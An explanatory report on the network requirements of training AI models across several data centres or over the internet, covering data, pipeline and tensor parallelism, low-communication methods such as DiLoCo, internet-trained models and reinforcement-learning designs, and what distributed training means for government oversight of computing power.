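# Training AI across loosely connected data centres: network requirements, costs and oversight

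## Training runs, network links and government oversight of computing power

Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do the calculations. For most of the field's history, they put all the accelerators for one training run in one building, because the chips exchange results constantly and links inside a building are far faster than links between cities. Some companies now divide a run among several data centres, and some start-ups have trained smaller models over the ordinary internet. Engineers must then fit the run's traffic onto slower links. The change also matters to governments, because several laws and proposals for overseeing AI are based on the assumption that a large run happens in one large, visible place.

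### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each next token. The developer wants to reduce the error, which is the gap between the prediction and the actual next token.

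*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) splits one training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the accelerators run some text through the model and compute the error. In the backward pass, they work back from the error to compute a gradient for each weight, a number that measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. In the third phase, they add up the gradients from many small batches until they have covered the full batch, which in large runs holds roughly one to ten million tokens. Finally, the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the weights. In synchronous pre-training, the usual arrangement, all machines combine their gradients before any of them takes the next step. The standard measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

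After pre-training, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of code, and a checking program or another model gives the attempt a reward. The model is then updated to make high-reward outputs more likely. An attempt recorded with its reward is called a rollout. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites than pre-training because the machines that produce rollouts (actors) can be separate from those that compute gradients (the learner).

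No single accelerator can train a large model. A high-end accelerator has tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, and Avesani and colleagues estimate that training needs four to ten times as much memory as the model itself. Training would also take too long. Extrapolating roughly from measurements on one accelerator, they estimate that a model of only 1.3 billion weights would need more than three years on that chip to process a trillion tokens.

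### What the machines send one another

Engineers split the work of training in three main ways, and large runs usually combine them. How well each method works over long distances depends on how much data it sends and how often. The link needs enough bandwidth (the amount of data it carries per second) and low enough latency (the time a message takes to arrive).

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before each weight update, the copies must combine their gradients using an all-reduce, which sums the gradients across machines and gives each machine the total. Every copy then makes the same update. The message is as large as the model but is sent only once per step. With *M* bytes of gradients and *p* participants arranged in a ring, each participant sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes. The traffic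 per machine therefore approaches twice the size of the gradients and barely grows as more machines join.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's stack of layers among accelerators, so that one holds the first few layers, the next holds the following few, and so on. Activations, the intermediate results for the text being processed, pass forward through the accelerators, and the matching gradients pass back. The size of a transfer is the number of sequences multiplied by their length, the width of the model and the bytes per number. In modern large models, that quickly exceeds 32 megabytes, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library in Large-scale GPU Training* (2025). Each transfer goes only to the next machine in line, but every small batch requires one, and a machine sits idle until its input arrives.

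Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrix multiplications across several accelerators, which must merge their partial results before the layer can finish. The standard scheme needs two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass and two more on the backward pass.

Avesani and colleagues work through data, pipeline and tensor parallelism for a small model with 128 million weights and 12 layers on eight accelerators. Data parallelism exchanges 256 megabytes of gradients once per step. For each small batch, pipeline parallelism sends about 50 megabytes across each boundary between stages in the forward pass and the same amount in the backward pass. Tensor parallelism runs an all-reduce over 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. If all eight accelerators form one tensor-parallel group, a full step of 524,288 tokens takes 16 small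 batches and the group merges about 39 gigabytes, about 150 times the volume of the data-parallel exchange.

These proportions shift as models grow, because widening a model adds weights faster than it adds activations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, a width of 12,288 and a batch of about 3.2 million tokens. Its gradients total 350 gigabytes per step at two bytes per number. The traffic across one pipeline boundary is about 157 gigabytes for the whole batch, counting both directions, and parallel copies of the model would each carry only a share of it. This helps explain the rule of thumb, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from earlier work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, that data parallelism does better where latency is the constraint and pipeline parallelism does better where bandwidth is.

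Designers commonly keep tensor parallelism inside one server and run the other two methods across servers. For runs that span more than one site, they usually start with data parallelism.

### How fast the links are

Network engineers measure data in bits, while chip makers often use bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 1 gigabyte (GB) is 8 gigabits (Gbit), and a link of 800 Gbit/s moves 100 GB each second. The gradients of a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 200 GB, or 1,600 Gbit, which that link can send in two seconds.

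The fastest links join accelerators within a server or a rack. The chip designer NVIDIA lists 900 GB/s per accelerator for the Hopper generation of its NVLink interconnect, 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell and a preliminary 3,600 GB/s for Rubin. The Rubin number is still uncertain, because another NVIDIA page lists 216 TB/s for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, or 3,000 GB/s each. These figures also overstate one-way speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 3,600 GB/s as bidirectional, so data flowing one way gets half of it.

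The speed falls by a factor of about nine between the servers of a cluster. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 800 Gbit/s for the network card in Blackwell Ultra systems, and NVIDIA gives 1,600 Gbit/s per accelerator for Rubin.

Links between data centres have no standard speed because the owner decides how much fibre to lease or lay and how much optical equipment to attach. One channel of light on a long-distance fibre typically carries 100 to 800 Gbit/s, and a pair of fibres carries dozens of channels. All the accelerators at a site share this capacity, so a hypothetical 50,000 Gbit/s link between two sites with 100,000 accelerators each would provide 0.5 Gbit/s per accelerator.

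Public internet connections run from tens of megabits to a few gigabits per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 experiment that trained models with one billion weights over 0.5 Gbit/s links between workers, while making good use of the accelerators.

| Link | Typical speed, one way | Time to send 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Within a server or rack (Blackwell) | 7,200 Gbit/s per accelerator | 0.2 seconds |
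| Between servers in a cluster (Blackwell Ultra) | 800 Gbit/s per accelerator | 2 seconds |
| Between data centres | 100 Gbit/s for a slow single channel; 10,000 Gbit/s or more for a well-equipped fibre pair | 16 seconds; 0.16 seconds |
| Public internet | 0.5 Gbit/s per participant | 53 minutes |

Adding fibre increases bandwidth but does not reduce latency. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta that are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Light travels through glass at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between the sites takes at least 11 milliseconds. That is too slow for the small tensor-parallel example above, which needs an exchange every 1.5 milliseconds. The delay would barely affect training that exchanges gradients once per step, with steps that last seconds.

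### Why governments look at computing power

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centres and computation it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They note that more training computation has reliably produced more capable general-purpose models, and that the computation used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. A regulator who can see and influence large amounts of computation therefore has some control over the most capable systems. Datasets, algorithms and trained weights are harder to control, because anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost. According to the paper, computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern.

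A cluster for training a leading AI model is large enough to detect. It holds tens of thousands of accelerators, and by one calculation an Amazon system of 20,000 NVIDIA chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such a system sits in an industrial building that can cover several football fields, costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a power allocation. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and finding one does not reveal what it computes, since most large data centres do other work as well.

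Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can also be quantified in a way that a research team's talent cannot. An inspector can count a cluster's chips, look up how many operations each performs per second and calculate the maximum number of operations the cluster could perform in a month.

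Finally, few firms supply computing power. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. NVIDIA held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Sastry and colleagues note that these shares could change. The other three claims remain the standard rationale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still starts from the premise that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

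A single large cluster is easy for a government to oversee. It draws its power at one place, a satellite can photograph it, an inspector can visit it, and one operator can count the chips and cut off a customer. A US executive order of October 2023 required reporting of clusters that were in a single data centre, had links of more than 100 Gbit/s and exceeded a set computing speed. The order was revoked in January 2025.

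Some of the properties depend less than others on training in a single building. Chips can be counted wherever they are, and the same few firms make them. A very large site is also easier to detect, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that detectability might suffer if training across many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, became more viable.

### Distributed and decentralised training

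That footnote uses the word "decentralized" for any such spreading. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policy discussion needs two words, because the number of sites and the number of parties in control are separate matters. Distributed training, in their usage, takes place across physically distant pools of computing power under one coordinating party. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company trained across multiple data centres at distances it has not made public. (Engineers have long used the same term for any training on more than one chip, which now covers every large model.)

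Decentralised training uses computers from a community of contributors, with no central coordinator. For example, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights, with contributors on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Full decentralisation is more an aim than an achievement so far, since Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had reached it. Both kinds of training can use low-communication training, in which copies of the model combine their changes only occasionally or in compressed form.

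Companies spread training runs across sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough to supply some 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5,000 megawatts or more by 2030. Finding that much power, along with the necessary land and permits, is harder at one site than at several. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The trade publication Converge Digest likewise describes Microsoft's network as a way around local energy limits. Spreading a run also lets a company use chips it already owns. According to Converge Digest, the same network joins several generations of Microsoft's supercomputers. Decentralised projects spread runs to pool enough hardware to build openly available models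 that can compete with those of the largest companies.

A fast connection between two sites is weak evidence that one synchronous run spans them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a mix of pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and presents the network as a way to allocate these jobs among sites. The Wisconsin site could be pre-training one model while the Atlanta site generates data for another.

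## Why synchronous pre-training needs fast links, and how far this can be relaxed

To pre-train one model across its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, Microsoft would have to send each site's gradients to the other before either could start the next step. This is practical only if each transfer takes much less time than the computing between transfers. Start-ups that train over the internet face the same problem with links that are thousands of times slower. Since 2023, researchers have cut the traffic by factors of hundreds with a small loss in model quality, and contributors working over the internet have used such a method to train a model with 72 billion weights. That run used about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading model.

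### Where the machines wait

Suppose many sites each hold a full copy of a model with 8 billion weights. Each site runs the forward and backward passes independently on its own share of the batch. The all-reduce then combines the gradients from every copy, so a site that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one. At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 16 GB. In a ring with many participants, each site sends nearly twice that, about 32 GB or 256 Gbit, which takes about 26 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. No site can start the next forward pass until the transfer ends and it has updated its weights.

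Suppose the computing in each step takes 5 seconds. The accelerators then work for 5 of every 31 seconds, a compute utilisation of 16 percent. To reach 95 percent, the transfer would have to take about a quarter of a second, which requires almost 1,000 Gbit/s. Engineers can overlap part of the transfer with the computing, because the backward pass produces gradients one layer at a time and the network can carry the first ones while the accelerators compute the rest, but this saves a few seconds at most. Adding accelerators at each site makes the imbalance worse, because it shortens the computing but not the 26-second transfer.

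With 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and batches of 4 million tokens, the model needs 40,000 steps. The transfers alone would take 12 days at 10 Gbit/s and about eight months at 0.5 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and finds that ordinary data-parallel training would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload at 60 Mbit/s.

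### Why tensor parallelism is harder to stretch

With tensor parallelism, training would have to wait for signals between distant sites many times in every step. Suppose the 8-billion-weight model has 32 layers and a company splits every layer between Wisconsin and Atlanta. With four all-reduces per layer, each small batch would need 128. A signal takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel one way, so the delay alone would add at least 0.7 seconds to each small batch, however much fibre the company bought.

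As in the earlier, smaller example, the volume of data exchanged is also far larger than in data parallelism. With a width of 4,096, the all-reduces merge roughly 4,200 GB for a batch of 4 million tokens, compared with 16 GB of gradients. Software also cannot postpone the exchange, because a layer missing half its partial results has no usable output. In data parallelism, a full copy of the model can take a step using only its own gradient.

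Pipeline parallelism falls in between. No participant has to hold the whole model, so machines with little memory can take part. Epoch AI describes how the start-up Pluralis Research used it to train a model with 8 billion weights, after restricting the activations to a form up to 100 times smaller. Widening the model also reduces traffic relative to computation, because computation grows with the square of the width while traffic grows only in proportion to it. Most large experiments, though, have kept each copy of the model in one place and reduced how often the copies exchange data.

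### DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", proposed the method that most later work builds on. An inner optimiser trains each copy of the model separately, and an outer optimiser combines the results. Let θ be the shared weights, *n* the number of copies and *H* the number of steps between exchanges. One round goes as follows.

1. Every copy starts from the same θ.
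2. Copy *i* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data with the inner optimiser, usually a standard one called AdamW, and ends with weights θᵢ.
3. Each copy calculates a pseudo-gradient, the difference between where it started and where it ended: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The copies average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*.
5. The outer optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. It keeps a running total *v* of past updates, called momentum: *v* ← *μv* + Δ, and then θ ← θ − *η*(Δ + *μv*).

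Here *η* is the outer learning rate, which scales the update, and *μ* sets how much earlier updates contribute to it. If one weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 in one copy and 0.94 in another, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. With *μ* = 0 and *η* = 1, the new shared value is 0.92, the plain average of the two copies. Momentum moves the weight further when successive rounds change it in the same direction, and in practice this gives much better models than plain averaging.

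Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. The case for treating it as one is therefore mostly experimental. In 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that eight copies of a model trained on web text did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

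In the 8-billion-weight example, exchanging once every 100 steps gives 500 seconds of computing for each 26-second transfer at 10 Gbit/s, which raises utilisation from 16 to 95 percent.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. Once per round, every copy still sends a message as large as the whole model while the accelerators sit idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes.

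Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and 100 steps per round, for example, the copies exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Training continues during the transfer. When the combined fragment arrives a few steps later, each copy blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. The copies also round each number in the pseudo-gradient to four bits before sending it, but the results are added up at full precision.

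DiLoCo needs about two-thirds more memory than data-parallel training, because each copy of the model also stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum. If the copies synchronise one fragment of the model at a time, most of this extra data can stay in ordinary computer memory until its fragment is due to be synchronised. For a model with 100 billion weights, this reduces the extra memory needed on the accelerators to about 2 percent.

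In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, the streaming version reached 95 percent utilisation with 1 to 5 Gbit/s between sites, while data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. The bandwidth needed for streaming stayed roughly constant because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send data. The simulator ignored the network inside each site. In actual training runs with two copies, on models of up to 4 billion weights, the reported quality was similar to that of data-parallel training.

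The three changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train models with 1.5 billion weights using the overlap without the fragments. The training diverged (the error grew out of control) after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The researchers concluded that the fragments are crucial for keeping the overlap stable.

### Letting the copies drift apart

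Streaming DiLoCo still requires the copies to move in step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each copy trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central program, the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of copies, usually one, have reported, then allows a short grace period for others. It combines the fragments it has, giving more weight to copies that have processed more tokens, and sends the result to every copy. A copy that fails drops out. When its machines recover, it fetches recent weights from a healthy copy and rejoins.

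Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, highlights two comparisons with data-parallel training. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centres, while data-parallel training needs 198 Gbit/s. It also spends 88 percent of its time on useful training under heavy hardware failures, compared with 27 percent for data-parallel training. Both pairs of numbers appear in the paper and come from simulations.

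The bandwidth comparison assumes a model with 5 billion weights, one second of computing per step, a target of 95 percent utilisation, and four-bit numbers sent by Decoupled DiLoCo. With 16-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s, still 60 times less than data-parallel training needs. If each step took five seconds, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 0.17 Gbit/s with four-bit numbers, and data-parallel training would need 40 Gbit/s.

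The failure comparison assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The 27 percent figure is for a system that cannot continue without the failed chips. A system that drops them and continues, as Google's engineers already do, reaches 58 percent. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison, and Decoupled DiLoCo uses it in its conclusion.

The team also trained a real model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, removing machines according to a simulated log of failures. It averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, against 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training without failures. In a separate comparison at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, the two methods' text scores were within a point of each other, but Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower on images at all three sizes, by 0.8, 2.1 and 0.9 points.

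The most direct test of distance used eight copies of a model with 12 billion weights, spread across four regions of the United States and connected by links that Douillard puts at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as with all eight copies in one data centre. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning such a run would have reserved more bandwidth.

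### What extra copies cost

Splitting a run into more copies tends to make the model worse, because each copy learns from less data between exchanges. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of nine sizes, with 20 tokens per weight and 30 steps between exchanges. The table gives the change in loss compared with data-parallel training. Loss measures the model's error on text held back from training.

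| Weights | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so closing even a 1 percent gap takes much more computation. On the curve fitted to data-parallel training, making up 1.1 percent takes a model about 12 percent larger, trained on 12 percent more tokens, which requires about a quarter more computation.

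They also fitted a single formula to all the DiLoCo results, with *N* for the number of weights:

loss ≈ 19.2 × *N*^(−0.0985) × *n*^(0.0116)

Each doubling of the number of copies raises the loss by about 0.8 percent. Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 copies, training would need six times the compute to reach the same quality. The study tested at most eight copies, so the figure for 10,000 is a guess about a very different system.

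The penalty shrinks as models grow, and Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data-parallel training. The evidence is good for two copies, but with four the improvement seems to stall. The penalty was 0.3 percent at both 2.4 and 10 billion weights, although the separate curves fitted to the smaller models predict that four copies would slightly outperform data-parallel training at 10 billion. The researchers extrapolated the settings for the largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, so better settings might close the gap.

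DiLoCo partly offsets the penalty by tolerating larger batches, which let a developer use more accelerators at once and finish in fewer steps. Even DiLoCo with a single copy of the model tolerates larger batches, and it had a lower loss than data-parallel training at every model size tested.

### Companies with their own fibre

A large company may not need to reduce communication between its sites. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights and 26 seconds of computing per step. Ordinary data-parallel training needed about 324 Gbit/s between sites for 95 percent utilisation, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 34 Gbit/s. Using more accelerators to shorten the steps to 2.6 seconds would raise the data-parallel requirement to around 3,200 Gbit/s, which a well-equipped pair of fibres can still carry.

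Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models this way, synchronously across several data centres, according to its 2023 technical report. It used model parallelism within each large group of chips and data parallelism between groups. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar arrangement with multiple groups of 8,960 chips. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run also spanned several data centres.

These disclosures show that synchronous pre-training of a leading model can extend beyond one building. They do not show how far apart the buildings can be, since neighbouring buildings on one campus would also count as several data centres. They are also not evidence for DiLoCo, which Google's tests described above tried only on models with up to 12 billion weights.

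### Models trained over the internet

The two best-documented training runs over the internet are INTELLECT-1 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*) and Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The compute figures in the table below use the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion |
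| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Copies at one time | up to 14, each on 8 NVIDIA H100 chips | up to 20, each on at least 8 NVIDIA B200 chips |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Compression of each message | 4 times | 146 times |
| Computing time, then exchange time | 38 minutes, then 7.8 minutes | 20 minutes, then 70 seconds |
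| Compute utilisation | 83% | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with eight-bit pseudo-gradients, over connections of 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s in North America, Europe and Asia. Each copy of the model fitted inside one server, so only the DiLoCo exchanges crossed the internet. Distance made a clear difference. When all the servers were in the United States, the typical exchange took under two minutes and utilisation was 96 percent. The system coped with servers joining and leaving, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved version of the model.

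On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a somewhat larger model trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9, and the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 35.1. The models learned from different data, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the training method mattered.

Covenant-72B used much stronger compression. Its method, SparseLoCo, splits the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. Each copy stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes are still sent eventually.

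Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards paid through a blockchain, so some participants might submit useless or harmful updates. To guard against this, a validator program checked how much a sample of the updates improved the model on small amounts of data, and chose at most 20 contributors per round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Each needed at least eight B200 chips, which meant running data-centre servers rather than home computers.

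The communication figures for Covenant-72B are hard to reconcile. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 146-fold compression, each message is about 2 GB, so downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes, but the reported time is 70 seconds. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the downloads would take about 80 seconds. The run would then have needed connections of around 4 Gbit/s, which is fast for the public internet.

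Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventional 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B had newer training data, which could hide a loss of quality from the compressed exchanges. Still, a usable model of this size is strong evidence that the method still works at 72 billion weights.

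### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released a few months later, falls within the same range. The controlled comparisons between DiLoCo and data-parallel training used even less compute. The Google model with 5 billion weights and a trillion training tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total. Nobody has yet directly measured the quality penalty in a frontier run.

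The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the training speed of a leading data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest collaborative computing effort to date. At its peak speed it could have completed a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not a current leading model. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion of equipment, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

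Epoch AI expects existing compression methods to keep bandwidth from being the main obstacle. It thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough accelerators to reach the frontier this decade, and that companies that own enough will prefer to connect them with dedicated fibre.

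## How reinforcement learning separates gathering experience from updating the model

DiLoCo and its successors let copies of a model exchange gradients less often. In reinforcement learning, the actors that generate rollouts compute no gradients and can be hundreds of miles from the learner. They still need each new version of the weights, which is as large as a set of gradients. Slow links are workable mainly because the actors can keep generating rollouts with the old weights while the new ones arrive.

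### One cycle

Suppose a model is learning to write code, with the learner in one data centre and actors in several others. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The learner publishes its current weights, and the actors load them.
2. Each actor takes tasks from a shared list and generates attempts, one token at a time. During an attempt, the model may run its code in a test environment and read the result before continuing.
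3. A checking program or a reward model gives each attempt a reward. This can happen at the actor's site or the learner's.
4. The finished rollouts go to a buffer, a store from which the learner draws its batches.
5. The learner computes gradients from a batch, updates the weights and publishes them again.

Papers on language models often call the learner the "trainer" and the actors "generators" or "rollout workers".

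Many current methods judge an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta built for its Llama models and reports tests with four attempts at each of 512 tasks per batch. If one attempt at a task earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the average is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which gives 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

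In the simplest arrangement, the same accelerators generate a full batch of rollouts, then train on it before generating more. With separate machines, the actors can generate the next batch while the learner trains on the last one.

### From video games to language models

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential version of this design for programs that learn to play video games. In A3C, an earlier system, each worker played the game, computed gradients from its own play and sent them to a central server. IMPALA's actors instead send their experience, meaning what the program saw, what it did and what reward it got. Each actor fetches the latest weights before each new stretch of play. The learner may have made several updates by the time the experience arrives, so IMPALA corrects mathematically for the difference between the actor's weights and the learner's.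 It handled 250,000 frames of video per second with 500 ordinary processor cores for the actors and one GPU for the learner.

IMPALA's models had at most 1.6 million weights, so a copy took up a few megabytes. Even at this scale, the weights could account for nearly all the traffic. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the actors together send 100,000 images per second, at about 21 kilobytes each, and fetch a 30-megabyte model after every 20 images. The images make up only 2 GB/s of the 148 GB/s total.

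SEED RL avoids this by running the model only at the learner. The actors run the game, send each image to the learner and receive an action back. This cuts traffic by up to 99 percent and moves the model's calculations from ordinary processors to accelerators, which do them far more efficiently. *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL* (Espeholt, 2020) estimates that IMPALA would need 14,000 processors to match the speed that SEED RL reached with 4,160.

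The drawback of SEED RL is that every step of the game requires a round trip over the network. Between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, each trip would take at least 11 milliseconds, so a 1,000-step game would involve at least 11 seconds of waiting. An actor can use that time by running several games at once. But SEED RL keeps all the accelerators with the learner, so a company short of electricity could move only the game simulators, which are seldom the main use of electricity when the model is large.

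Generating rollouts with a language model itself takes many accelerators. LlamaRL therefore uses an arrangement like IMPALA's, in which one group of accelerators generates rollouts, another trains the model, and the system copies the updated weights back to the first group. For a model with 405 billion weights, Wu and colleagues gave each group 512 accelerators. A training step took 59.5 seconds, compared with 635.8 seconds when all 1,024 accelerators alternated between the two jobs.

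Only part of this tenfold gain comes from doing both jobs at once. Separating the groups also let the engineers split each copy of the model among fewer accelerators and use eight-bit numbers for generation. In a version that gained less from this splitting and used no eight-bit numbers, a step took 240.8 seconds. Copying the weights took 2.31 seconds, but over the fast links inside a cluster. The results therefore show that separating the jobs helps, but not whether they can run in different cities.

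LlamaRL's two groups still exchange data at the end of every step, which is a problem when some rollouts take much longer than others. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some tasks the longest 1 percent of rollouts were at least ten times as long as the median. If all the actors must finish before any can receive new weights, most of them wait for a few slow ones.

Laminar, a system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, removes this common waiting point. The learner sends its new weights to a relay program and immediately resumes training. The relay stores the weights in ordinary computer memory and passes them to other relays on the actors' machines. Each actor loads the latest version when it finishes its own batch, without waiting for the others. On up to 1,024 accelerators, Laminar processed up to 5.48 times as much training data per second as earlier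 systems. It too ran on fast links within a cluster, where its relays could send a model with 72 billion weights to 127 machines in under 1.6 seconds.

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor used reinforcement learning to train Composer 2, a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights, across three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors. No single region could hold the learner, the actors and the hundreds of thousands of test environments. Like SEED RL's game simulators, many of these environments could run apart from the accelerators, because the model contacts them only when it uses a tool, not for every token.

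### The size of the two flows

Actors send rollouts to the learner, which sends weights back. Suppose a batch contains 4,096 rollouts of 16,000 tokens each. For each token, an actor sends about eight bytes: four to identify the token and four for the probability that the actor's version of the model gave it, which the learner needs for its correction. The batch is then 4,096 × 16,000 × 8 bytes, or about 0.5 GB across all the actors, and would take about four seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s.

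A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and every actor site needs a copy. Ruan and colleagues calculate that sending one takes 1.3 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. The table extends the calculation to a model with a trillion weights, assuming the same batch of rollouts.

| | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, from all actors together | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
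| Weights, to each actor site | 16 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Time to send the weights at 1 Gbit/s | 128 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| At 10 Gbit/s | 13 seconds | 27 minutes |
| At 100 Gbit/s | 1.3 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

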